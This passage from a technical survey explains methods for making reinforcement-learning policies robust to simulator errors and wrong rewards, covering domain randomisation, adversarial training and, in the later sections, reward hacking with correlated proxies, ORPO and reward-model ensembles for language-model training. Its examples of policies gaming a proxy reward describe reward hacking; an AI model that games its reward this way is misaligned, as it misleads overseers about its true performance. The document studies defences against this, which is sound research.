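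Ruan and colleagues' method partly addresses Sniedovich's complaint that info-gap ignores everything beyond the nearest failure, because every possible model limits the choice. But it still measures distance from a single estimate and allows larger losses for models further from that estimate. If the estimate is poor, the true model may be one for which the method allows a large loss.

### The algorithm and its speed

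The balance condition has to hold for infinitely many transition models, so a computer can't check it for each one. Ruan and colleagues use duality to replace the condition with a finite problem that standard optimisation software can solve. This works for any distance that is a norm, such as the largest change in any single probability, and they give a similar conversion for the KL divergence.

Standard software is slow on this finite problem, so the paper also gives a faster algorithm. It treats the problem as a game in which two sides take turns, one adjusting the visits and the other adjusting a set of penalties for breaking the balance. The gap to the best solution shrinks in proportion to 1 over the number of rounds. Updating the penalties separates into small problems, one for each state, and solving these takes most of the computation in each round. Two variants update only a random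 selection of penalties each round.

On random problems with 17 states and 17 actions, the commercial solver Gurobi took an average of 552 seconds, while the main algorithm took 9.3 seconds and the faster of its two variants took 2.8 seconds. Gurobi took 9.3 seconds on an ordinary robust problem of the same size. The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithms because they stopped as soon as they were within 5% of Gurobi's answer.

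### What the experiments found

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on three small problems: a swimmer in a river, a machine that needs repairs, and a grid. In one set of tests, they computed policies from the correct transition probabilities, then altered those probabilities 1,000 times and compared each policy's return with its predicted return. The predicted return is the target for the robust satisficing method and the worst-case return for a robust MDP. They set the target as a percentage of the best nominal return. The table gives the results for the river, and its last column is the sum of each prediction and the reported median difference.

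| Method | Setting | Predicted return | Median return in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | None | 58.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust satisficing | Target 90% | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Robust satisficing | Target 80% | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Robust satisficing | Target 50% | 29.3 | 52.9 |
| Robust MDP | Radius 0.3 | 38.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust MDP | Radius 1.5 | 11.3 | 54.3 |

The ordinary policy usually returned less than predicted. With a 90% target, the robust satisficing policy typically did slightly better than predicted, while the robust MDP's predictions were much too low. Ruan and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method, and it is one for a user who needs a realistic forecast. But the median returns in the last column hardly vary, and those of the robust satisficing policies are slightly lower than the rest, so the method improved the forecast but not the median return. The machine and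 grid problems show the same pattern, with median returns within about one point of each other for the ordinary policy, the 90% target and a robust MDP with a radius of 0.3.

Another set of tests gives better evidence that the policies themselves improve. Ruan and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from limited data, chose each method's settings by cross-validation, and ran 5,000 new trials of 100 steps. In the river problem, the robust satisficing policies beat the ordinary, robust and distributionally robust ones in most cases, both on average and in the worst 10%, 20% and 30% of trials. A distributionally robust method treats the transition probabilities as random, with an unknown distribution. These tests covered errors that came from limited data, so they don't show how the method handles a simulator that leaves something out.

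The river has 10 states and the grid has 24, but a robot with a camera has far too many states to list. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic programming, the state-by-state method used in value iteration, can't yet solve their problem. They leave continuous states and actions to future work.

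## How are large policies trained to withstand simulator errors?

A robot with a camera needs a policy that works on images it has never seen, so developers usually use a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to raise the policy's return in simulated runs. Developers can combine a network with the robust Bellman equation. In *Learning Robust Options*, Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the value of each action, and based every update on the worst transition model in an uncertainty set. In simulated control problems, this network worked in a much broader range of physical conditions than a non-robust network did. But the developer still has to specify the set, and the training algorithm has to search it at every update. Other methods avoid this by training the policy in many different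 simulators or against an opponent.

### Domain randomisation

The standard method in robotics is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's settings from one run to the next:

1. Draw the settings, such as wheel slip and lighting, at random from ranges that the developer has chosen.
2. Run the policy in the simulator with those settings.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the average return over many such runs, then repeat.

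Domain randomisation assumes that reality resembles some combination of simulator settings within the randomised ranges. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to Jakobi, who in 1997 proposed fully randomising every part of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomising the rest. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues applied it to images by training a network to locate objects using only simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The network was accurate to 1.5 centimetres in the real world.

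Domain randomisation ranks policies by expected value, with the developer's parameter ranges as the prior. A high average limits how many simulators a policy can do badly in. If returns lie between 0 and 100 and the policy averages 95, it can return 50 or less in at most a tenth of the simulators, though the real environment may be in that tenth.

Wider ranges include more possible errors, but they can lower performance. If the slip error ranges from 0 to 1, policy A averages 80 and policy B 75, so training favours A. If the range extends to 2, the averages fall to 60 and 70, and training favours B. When the true error is only 0.1, B returns 79 and A would have returned 96, so the wider range lowers the return by 17 points. A policy with memory could avoid some of this loss by estimating the slip as it drives.

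Automatic domain randomisation adjusts the ranges of simulator parameters during training. It starts from values measured on the real system, then widens or narrows each range according to how well the policy performs at the edges of that range. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained this way tried to solve a Rubik's cube that needed 15 face rotations. It succeeded in 6 of 10 trials when sensors in the cube measured the face angles, and in 2 of 10 when it estimated them from camera images.

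### Does it work on real robots?

*RoboSeek* (2025) used randomisation to train a robot in simulation on four tasks, including pouring milk and scooping cereal. The real robot succeeded in 60% to 90% of attempts, depending on the task, compared with 20% to 50% when trained without randomisation. Success in the simulator was between 80% and 95%, so randomisation closed most of the gap between simulated and real performance.

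But randomisation doesn't make up for a poor simulator. *DISCOVERSE* (2025) compares several simulators by training the same kind of policy in each and testing it on real tasks. Random changes to the images raised average success from 14.5% to 26.5% with MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, and from 55% to 86.5% with the more realistic DISCOVERSE simulator. A policy trained on real data reached 98.5%.

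The most useful settings to vary also differed between two studies. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), varying the camera position and table height helped real robots more than varying the background or lighting alone, which helped only modestly. Varying everything at once worked best. For a walking humanoid in *VLK* (2026), varying the lighting raised success from 41% to 87%, while varying the camera raised it only to 48%. The *VLK* tests took place in a simulator with the same kinds of variation, so they are weaker evidence about real robots.

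*AffordSim* (2026) directly tests how wide a range should be. Researchers trained policies on simulated demonstrations of putting a banana on a plate, with the objects' positions varying over ranges of different widths. They ran 10 real trials per setting, always with the objects inside a 10 cm window. The table shows the success rates of a policy called Pi 0.5 and the average of three others, leaving out a fifth policy that always failed.

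| Range in training | Demonstrations | Pi 0.5 | Average of three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 cm | 300 | 30% | 13% |
| 15 cm | 675 | 40% | 20% |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 50% | 23% |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 40% | 23% |

Pi 0.5 did worse at 30 cm than at 20 cm, but only by one trial. If its true success rate were 45% at both ranges, it would still do at least one trial worse at 30 cm about 41% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the wider range did harm. The extra 1,500 demonstrations brought no visible benefit, though. The gains between 10 and 20 cm are also hard to interpret, because the number of demonstrations grew with the range. The first two rows are a fairer comparison, and there all four policies did better with some variation.

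Developers who can collect real data can use it alongside randomisation. *Physical AI* reports that training on real demonstrations and simulated data together raised average success from 45% to 83% across six real tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. The survey also warns that success under calibrated conditions doesn't guarantee success in untested ones.

Researchers have begun to use the same method for language models that operate software tools. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) replaces sensor noise with noisy text, unexpected physics with temporary tool errors, and clutter with irrelevant tools.

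### Training on the worst simulators

A policy can have a high average return and still fail in a few simulators. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, therefore maximised the average return over the worst fraction of simulators, a quantity known as conditional value at risk. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw many combinations of settings from a distribution, and run the policy once with each.
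2. Keep only the runs with the lowest returns, such as the worst tenth.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the return in those runs, then repeat.
4. If real trials are possible, make the settings that best explain their results more likely in future draws.

A developer can move gradually from expected value to maximin by lowering the fraction. Suppose slip errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Over the worst tenth of errors, A averages 62 and B 70.5, so training favours B. A fraction of 1 gives the ordinary average, which favours A. Training favours B at fractions below two thirds and A above it. Averaging over the worst simulators also gives a stronger guarantee than an ordinary average. If a policy averages 70 over the worst tenth of simulators, it returns at least 70 in the other nine tenths.

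In practice the match is only approximate, because the method ranks single runs, and a run can go badly by chance even in an easy simulator. Small fractions also made training unstable, since the policy had too few good runs to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used every run for the first few rounds.

In tests on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, ordinary policies trained with a torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass was even slightly different. Another policy was trained on the worst tenth of runs, with masses that varied around an average of 6 (standard deviation 1.5). It succeeded at nearly every mass tested, with almost no loss of return.

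Rajeswaran and colleagues also report that their policies withstood "unmodeled effects", meaning physical parameters that differ in the test but stay fixed in training, such as friction when training varies only the mass. The simulator already contains those parameters, so this is a much milder error than leaving the stairs out of the simulator.

### Training against an adversary

Both of these methods need a list of settings that might be wrong, and nobody can list them all. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, represented simulator errors as forces instead. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the effect is like an extra force against the robot's motion. A second agent, the adversary, learns which forces do the most damage:

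1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the policy for several rounds.
2. Keep the policy fixed and train the adversary, which gains whatever the policy loses.
3. Repeat both steps.

The developer chooses where the adversary can push and sets a limit on how hard, which acts as the error radius. A limit of zero gives ordinary training. If the limit is too high, the robot can't do the task and learns nothing useful.

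This game has an equilibrium at which the policy is the maximin choice and has a guaranteed minimum return against every permitted adversary. Alternating training may not reach it. The guarantee can also be too pessimistic, because the adversary sees the robot's state and can choose a new force at every step. As with a rectangular set, it can combine errors that no single constant could produce. The guarantee also doesn't cover errors that forces can't reproduce, such as stairs missing from a simulator with flat floors.

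Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies from different random starting points on each of five simulated tasks. On four tasks, adversarial training gave a higher average return than ordinary training even when nothing disturbed the robot. On the fifth, which was easy, both methods did about equally well.

*Taming the Adversary* (2026) explains that the adversary can learn faster than the policy, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. To stabilize training, some researchers have added conditions from control theory, which need extra tuning. Others let the adversary change only the robot's own actions, which is less suitable for lasting errors in the simulator's physics.

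A policy may also learn to resist only the adversary it trained with. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) trained a new adversary against each finished policy. Policies trained with one adversary performed fairly well under random noise, but those trained with a group did better against the new adversary. A developer should therefore test a policy against an adversary that wasn't used in its training.

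Adversarial training is also possible on real hardware. *LiRA* (2024) trained a walking robot for 160 episodes, about 80 minutes, and adjusted the adversary's strength automatically. The robot learned to relax its joints and walk in the direction of a push. The pushes were virtual, so the experiment doesn't show how the robot would handle an unplanned physical disturbance.

### Looking for avoidable failures

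An adversary that gains from every failure can simply make the task impossible. If furniture blocks the vacuum's dock, every policy returns zero, and training there teaches the robot nothing. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method called PAIRED, which looks for environments where the policy does badly but another policy could do well:

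1. A generator builds an environment, for example by placing walls and obstacles.
2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt the task.
3. The generator and the antagonist are rewarded by the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, which the protagonist learns to reduce.

The generator gets no reward for a blocked dock, because both agents fail there. It gets a reward of 50 for a room where the antagonist gets a return of 80 and the protagonist gets 30. As the protagonist masters each room, the generator has to build harder ones.

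The antagonist's return minus the protagonist's return estimates the protagonist's regret. At equilibrium, the generator produces the environments with the highest regret, which connects the method to the minimax regret rule. Before then, the antagonist may be far from the best possible policy, which makes the estimate too low. If both agents fail at a difficult but possible task, the generator is not rewarded for producing it again.

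PAIRED agents learned more complex behaviour and did better in unfamiliar simulated environments than agents trained by domain randomisation or against an adversary trained only to minimise their reward. PAIRED can prepare agents only for environments that its generator can build.

### Training the simulator instead

All of these methods try to make the policy withstand errors in the simulator. Dann and colleagues instead train the simulator so that policies can't exploit it. One player chooses a simulator, another looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value, and the first tries to make that gap small:

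min over simulators of max over policies of | real value − simulated value |.

If the largest gap between any policy's simulated and real values is 2 points, choosing the policy with the highest simulated value loses at most twice that gap, or 4 points, as with the simulation lemma.

Searching all policies takes too long, so Dann and colleagues use a *critic*, a network that scores transitions from one state to the next. The critic learns to score real transitions higher than simulated ones, and the simulator learns to produce transitions that score well. For continuous states, they limit how quickly the score can change between nearby next states. The largest difference in average score between real and simulated transitions is then the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the simulated outcomes would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. This distance shrinks as the two sets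 of outcomes get closer, whereas total variation can stay at its maximum until they overlap and so may not indicate how to improve the simulator.

The critic measures errors only on the available data, so the guarantee depends on coverage:

largest value gap ≤ g × L × κ × average one-step error on the data.

Here g is the discount factor, L limits how quickly a policy's value changes between nearby states, and κ is the coverage ratio introduced earlier. In the staircase example, κ was at least 100. If the data included the top of the stairs as often as the policy visited it, the ratio there would be 1.

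### Finding where the simulator is wrong

To improve coverage, a developer needs data from places where the simulator is wrong, but doesn't know in advance where they are. Dann and colleagues treat finding them as a reinforcement learning problem, which they call the *Error-MDP*. It has the same states, actions and transitions as the real environment, but the reward at each step is the simulator's one-step error. If the error is 1 at the top of the stairs and zero elsewhere, and the discount factor g is 0.99, a policy that spends a tenth of its discounted time there has a return of 10, and one that stays there all the time has a return of 100.

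They prove that the largest value gap is at most g × L × the best return in the Error-MDP. They call the two problems dual, but this is only an upper bound. A robot watching static on a television could have a high return in the Error-MDP if the simulator mispredicts the static, although that error doesn't affect any policy's value. Dann and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, which is that a robot might study its own chaotic motion after a fall. In practice they therefore add the task's normal reward, so that the search stays near behaviour that matters. The full method is:

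1. Collect real transitions with the current data-collection policy.
2. Train the critic to tell them apart from simulated transitions.
3. Train the simulator to raise the critic's scores for its own transitions.
4. Train the data-collection policy to find transitions with large errors while still earning task reward, then repeat.

This means deliberately sending the vacuum to the top of the stairs, which may be dangerous on real hardware. The guarantee for the repeated procedure also assumes good coverage, without a proof that the procedure achieves it. Another theorem shows that the two sides of the game converge on average, but it relies on a convexity condition that doesn't hold for a neural network's weights.

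### How well did it work?

Dann and colleagues first tested their method in a two-dimensional room divided by a wall with a narrow gap, where a strong wind pushed the robot downwards. Randomly collected data rarely included the gap. The critic identified the simulator's errors there, the method collected more data from the gap, and the final simulator predicted the wind correctly.

They then measured prediction error in five simulated control problems. The starting data contained few examples from sensitive regions, where a small change can have a large effect, such as when a foot touches the ground. The table gives the average error over five runs.

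| Problem | Numbers describing the state | Sensitive regions: ordinary fitting | Sensitive regions: new method | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20 times |
| Reacher | 8 | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55 times |
| Hopper | 14 | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86 times |
| Swimmer | 18 | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86 times |
| HalfCheetah | 23 | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74 times |

Average error over all regions also fell in four of the problems, but on the pendulum it rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison favours the new method because it could collect more data from the difficult regions, while the ordinary simulator learned only from the biased starting data. The new method's results also depended on how strongly training emphasised the new data. In a separate test on the hopper, the error was 0.077 with a strict limit on that emphasis and 0.119 with a looser one.

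In the policy-training experiment described at the start, only the new simulator worked for all four tasks. According to the paper's appendix, Dann and colleagues collected the data, then fitted a separate simulator to them by ordinary prediction and used it to train the policies. Both final simulators were fitted for predictive accuracy, so the improvement probably came from better data.

The problems were small. The longest state description had 23 numbers, far fewer than a camera image, and the networks had only 256 units per layer. The "real" environments were also simulators, and each method collected a million steps from them in the policy-training experiment. Dann and colleagues suggest language models as a future test.

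*Fail2Progress* (2025) further supports choosing training data based on where a system fails. Its method generates data aimed at a robot's observed failures. It succeeded in 86% of trials, compared with 48% for a form of domain randomisation. Each figure comes from 300 trials, split equally between tasks with three, five and seven objects. The advantage grew with the number of objects, from 31 percentage points with three to 46 with seven.

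### What is guaranteed and what has been observed?

The guarantees in the table apply only if training finds the best solution, which nobody can ensure for a large neural network.

| Method | Guarantee | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | The highest average return over the chosen ranges | Several kinds of real robot |
| EPOpt | The highest average return over the worst fraction of simulators | Simulated robots |
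| Adversarial training | A minimum return against every permitted disturbance | Simulated robots and one real walking robot |
| PAIRED | The smallest worst-case regret over environments the generator can build | Simulated environments |
| Policy-aware simulator learning | A limit on the simulator's value errors, if coverage is good | Small simulated control problems |

Domain randomisation has the weakest guarantee against a bad outcome but by far the most evidence from real robots. It may have more evidence partly because it is simple and more people have tried it, so the other methods wouldn't necessarily transfer less well.

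Real trials give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the simulator or on how well training went. Ten successes in ten independent trials rule out a failure rate above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. These bounds hold only for the conditions tested, so 300 successful runs on one floor don't bound the failure rate in a house with stairs.

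## How can a policy be protected against a wrong reward?

Even 300 successful real trials prove little if success is measured with a wrong reward. A developer can protect a policy against reward errors much as against simulator errors, by training it for the worst reward in a set. Reward errors are easier to handle in one respect, because a wrong reward doesn't change where a given policy takes the robot, and so leaves the policy's occupancy measure unchanged. Choosing which rewards belong in the set is harder.

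Maximin picks the same policy as ordinary training if the set of possible rewards contains every reward that differs from the proxy by at most c at each step. The worst reward in that set subtracts c from every step, which lowers every policy's return by c/(1 − g) and leaves the ranking unchanged. The set is also unrealistic. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that in many real cases of reward hacking the proxy differs from the true reward by an arbitrarily large amount in some states.

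### Proxies that work for familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues start with how people choose a proxy. A traffic engineer might reward self-driving cars for their average speed, because faster traffic usually means shorter journeys when people drive normally. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for normal driving, but it may be useless if the cars drive in any other way.

They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, with r above zero, over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues had called a proxy "unhackable" only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling, which almost no real proxy is.

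Suppose the vacuum's reference policy takes three kinds of step. The proxy reward counts dust entering the bin, and the true reward counts dirt leaving the house.

| Kind of step | Share of the reference policy's steps | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving over clean floor | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Picking up new dirt | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Tipping out dust and picking it up again | 1% | 2 | −1 |

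The proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.83 under the reference policy, which would look good in most validation reports. The correlation is this high only because the reference policy rarely takes the third kind of step. A policy that takes only that kind of step raises the average proxy reward from 0.515 to 2 and lowers the average true reward from 0.485 to −1.

### Penalising distance from the reference policy

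Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), rewards proxy gains but charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy. It needs two quantities, with each occupancy measure scaled to add up to 1 so that returns become averages per step:

- *m* is the gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy.
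- *X* is the chi-squared distance between the two occupancy measures, which adds up the squared changes in visits, each divided by the reference policy's share.

In these units, ORPO looks for the policy with the highest value of

m − √((1 − r²)X).

If r is 1, the proxy is perfect on the reference policy's behaviour and the penalty disappears. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens.

Developers of language models already use this kind of penalty, but they usually compare the probabilities of actions and measure the difference with the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing occupancy measures instead, and using another divergence. Policies that choose similar actions can lead to very different places. A robot that turns left instead of right at one doorway has changed a single action, but it may then spend the rest of the day at the top of the stairs. A comparison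 of occupancy measures includes that time, whereas a comparison of actions may show almost no difference.

The chi-squared distance, X, matters because it grows quickly when a policy does something that the reference policy hardly ever did. Suppose a new policy spends 1% of its time on an action that the reference policy took once in a million steps. The KL divergence is only 0.08, while X is 100. The proxy could be wrong about that action by 1,000 standard deviations, and the error would add only 1 to the proxy's variance under the reference policy. Under the new policy, the same error would average 10 standard deviations per step, which is the square root of X.

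Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, language-model training and a small grid world. Policies trained with occupancy penalties did better on the true reward in all five. In some, it was hard to find an action penalty that prevented hacking but still let the policy improve. Results also depended less on the penalty's strength with the chi-squared penalty than with the KL penalty. But a later paper points out that Laidlaw and colleagues set the penalty using the true reward, which a developer can't do in practice.

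### Training for the worst correlated reward

The later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), applies maximin directly. Of all the rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, an imagined adversary picks the one that gives the trained policy the lowest return. Training seeks the policy with the highest return under the adversary's choice.

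Their proof uses Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and call the rescaled proxy P. Any true reward in the set can then be written as

R = rP + √(1 − r²)·N,

where N is the part of the true reward that the proxy misses. N also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it is uncorrelated with P.

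Now let L be the new policy's visits to a pair of state and action divided by the reference policy's visits to it. L − 1 is the relative change in visits, and it splits in the same way:

L − 1 = mP + D.

The first part is the change that follows the proxy score, and D is the rest of the change. X is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's steps, so the average of D² is X − m².

The policy's true gain is the average of (L − 1)R. When the two expressions are multiplied out, the cross terms average zero, because P is uncorrelated with both N and D. This leaves

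true gain = rm + √(1 − r²) × average of DN.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of DN can't be lower than −√(X − m²). Therefore

true gain ≥ rm − √(1 − r²)·√(X − m²).

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the true reward. Nobody knows that standard deviation, but it multiplies every policy's bound equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

The adversary can reach this bound by making N proportional to −D, that is, by giving a low reward wherever the new policy goes more often than the proxy score explains. So the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the true reward. The set of rewards isn't rectangular, because the correlation links the errors in different states. A non-rectangular set made the worst case hard to compute for transition errors, but here the worst case has a formula.

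### When is an improvement guaranteed?

Suppose a policy gains two standard deviations of proxy reward (m = 2) and is at distance X = 10 from the reference policy.

| Correlation r | Gain expected from the proxy, rm | Largest loss from what the proxy misses | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 1.07 | +0.73 |
| 0.77 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 2.24 | −1.44 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the policy is certain to beat the reference policy. With 0.4, it could be 1.44 standard deviations worse.

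Rearranging the bound gives a simple test. For a policy with a positive proxy gain, an improvement is guaranteed exactly when

m²/X > 1 − r².

The left side, m²/X, is the share of the policy's change in behaviour that follows the proxy score. The right side is the share of the true reward's variance that the proxy does not explain. In the example, m²/X is 0.4, which satisfies the inequality when r is above 0.77. When r is only 0.4, at least 84% of the change has to follow the proxy.

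Staying closer to the reference policy doesn't help a policy pass this test. If the developer tosses a coin before each run to choose between the new policy and the reference policy, m and the square root of X both halve. The guaranteed gain at r = 0.4 goes from −1.44 to −0.72, so a loss is still possible. To make the guaranteed gain positive, the policy has to change its behaviour in a different direction.

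For the vacuum, with r = 0.83, the method separates the honest policy from the hacking one:

| Policy | m | X | ORPO score | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks up new dirt | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Always tips out dust and picks it up again | 2.86 | 99 | −2.62 | −2.86 | −2.86 |

Ordinary training on the proxy would choose the second policy, while both penalised methods choose the first. The second policy's actual loss equals its bound, so its true reward is as low as the correlation allows.

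The test also gives each policy an info-gap robustness, if the requirement is to match the reference policy. The honest policy meets this requirement for any correlation r above 0.38, while the hacking policy would need an r of 0.96. A developer who doesn't know r can still compare these thresholds, although choosing a value of r for training is a separate problem.

### How much does this add to ORPO?

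Dividing ORPO's score by r also gives a lower bound on the true gain. In the example with m = 2 and X = 10, that bound is 0.69 at r = 0.9 and −2.25 at r = 0.4. The maximin bound is tighter, at 0.73 and −1.44. But both bounds are positive exactly when m²/X is above 1 − r², so the maximin method doesn't identify any more policies that are sure to beat the reference policy.

ORPO and maximin can choose different policies from that set, though. At r = 0.9, ORPO gives the policy with m = 2 and X = 10 a score of 0.62. It gives 0.56 to a more modest policy with m = 1 and X = 1, whose change in behaviour follows the proxy exactly, so it picks the first. Maximin picks the second because its guaranteed gain is 0.90, compared with 0.73 for the first.

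### Rewards built from known features

Some correlated rewards are absurd, such as one that punishes cars for driving at exactly 43 kilometres per hour. Training against these may make a policy too cautious. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore offer a second version for developers who know which features the true reward depends on but not how much each one matters. This version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, with no negative weights. For traffic, the features might be journey time, smooth acceleration and the gap between cars.

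The adversary can now choose only the weights, which must still give the right correlation and standard deviation. This narrows the set a great deal. With two features, at most two weightings are possible.

The computation first recombines the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance under the reference policy. It can then find the worst weight for each recombined feature separately, and it sets any negative weight to zero. Forbidding negative weights on the recombined features isn't quite the same as forbidding them on the original ones.

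This version lets a person read the worst-case weights. If the adversary puts nearly all the weight on journey time, the policy is most exposed there, and the developer can revise the proxy. The drawback is that someone has to know the features. Liu, Sun and Zheng didn't use this version for insulin dosing, because choosing among the many health measures in the simulator would have required medical knowledge.

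### Estimating the distance

Both methods need the ratio L, and a camera robot visits far too many states for anyone to count. Developers estimate it with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the new policy's steps from the reference policy's. If it is confident that a step came from the new policy, L is large there. The training loop is:

1. Run the reference policy and rescale the proxy to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
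2. Run the current policy and train the discriminator on both sets of steps.
3. Estimate m and X, and from them the guaranteed gain.
4. Adjust the policy to raise the guaranteed gain, then repeat from step 2.

Liu, Sun and Zheng found that the discriminator in ORPO's published code hardly learned anything. In the traffic problem its loss stayed at about 1.4, the same as if it always guessed fifty-fifty. Such a discriminator estimates L as 1 everywhere, so there is almost no penalty when the policy goes somewhere new. With many more training steps, the loss fell below 0.2. Even then, the estimate improves slowly with data. Their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about 16 times as many samples.

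### Results in five environments

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their two versions with ORPO and with a variant of ORPO that had the better-trained discriminator. Every policy learned from the proxy alone. For each problem, they tried values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the value that gave the best worst-case return.

| Problem | Proxy reward | True reward | r used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars merging onto a highway | Speed, acceleration, gap between cars | Journey time, acceleration, gap between cars | 0.3 |
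| Lockdown policy in a pandemic | Infections, level of restrictions, smooth changes | The same, plus political cost | 0.7 |
| Insulin dosing | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk from blood glucose | 0.9 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Watered tomatoes, plus a large bonus for standing at the sprinkler | Watered tomatoes | 0.4 |
| Language-model training | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | 0.4 |

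The general maximin policy had the highest worst-case return, and the linear version came second in the problems where it was used. When the adversary could choose only feature weights, the linear version did better than the general one. The linear version performed worse when the true reward depended on features that were absent from its training, but this hardly affected the general version.

These results are less impressive than they sound. The new methods are trained to maximise worst-case return, and the evaluation used the same r as the training, so they should score best on this measure. The worst-case figure also leaves out behaviour that the reference policy never showed. The paper claims only that the new policies remain competitive with the others on the true reward, so a developer who switched from ORPO might see no difference in practice.

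For the traffic and pandemic problems, Liu, Sun and Zheng also drew 1,000 random sets of feature weights at each of several correlations and computed every policy's average return. The general version had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, even though it was trained with a single value of r. This suggests that its caution also helps with ordinary rewards in the set, at least in two simulated problems.

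Some of the benefit came from training the discriminator properly. That change alone improved ORPO's worst-case return and greatly reduced the time its policies spent in situations the reference policy never reached. Anyone who already uses ORPO should probably fix the discriminator's training before changing the method.

### Reward models that disagree

In language-model training, the proxy is usually a learned reward model. The standard method, described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, maximises the average score minus b times the KL divergence from a reference policy, which is usually the model before this stage of training. A larger b keeps the policy closer to the reference.

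The best policy for this objective takes each response's probability under the reference policy, multiplies it by e^(score/b), and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reward model overrates one response by 2 points, that response's probability relative to the others is e^(2/b) times what it should be. This factor is 1.2 when b is 10, 7.4 when b is 1, and about 485 million when b is 0.1, so a light penalty offers very little protection against a single bad score.

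A common precaution is to train several reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random starting point. This group is called an *ensemble*. On familiar responses the members should give similar scores, because the data determine them. On strange responses they may disagree, and their disagreement is a warning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, trace three rules for combining the scores to a 2024 paper by Coste and colleagues:

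- *Mean:* use the average score.
- *Worst case:* use the lowest score.
- *Variance penalty:* use the average minus a constant times the variance of the scores.

Suppose five reward models all give response A a score of 3. Four of them give response B a score of 5, and the fifth gives it 0. The mean rule ranks B higher, by 4 to 3, while the worst-case rule ranks A higher, by 3 to 0. The variance penalty, with a constant of one half, also ranks A higher because it lowers B's score to 1.5.

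### A formula that connects the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one idea. Treat the ensemble's scores for a response as equally likely values of its true reward. An adversary may change these probabilities to make the average reward lower, but must pay b times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. The result is the *effective reward*:

effective reward = −b × log(average of e^(−reward/b)).

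If rewards of 1 and 3 are equally likely and b = 1, the adversary does best by raising the probability of the lower reward from 50% to 88%. This lowers the average reward to 1.24 but adds a penalty of 0.33, so the effective reward is 1.57. The effective reward approaches the minimum as b shrinks, because the penalty for changing the probabilities becomes small, and approaches the mean as b grows.

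| b | Effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | −3.00 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The last column applies the variance penalty with its constant set to 1/(2b). The result equals the effective reward when the possible rewards are normally distributed, and approximates it otherwise. The approximation works well for large b but fails badly for small b, where it gives −3 although neither reward is below 1.

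Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as a default. An ensemble usually has between three and ten members, which is too few to estimate anything more detailed than a mean and a variance. Even the variance estimate is rough. With five members and normally distributed scores, its standard error is about 71% of the true variance.

They use the same b for the adversary as for the penalty on the policy, so the developer doesn't have to choose another constant. This choice also makes the formula more pessimistic when the policy is freer to move, which seems sensible. But they acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and needn't be equal.

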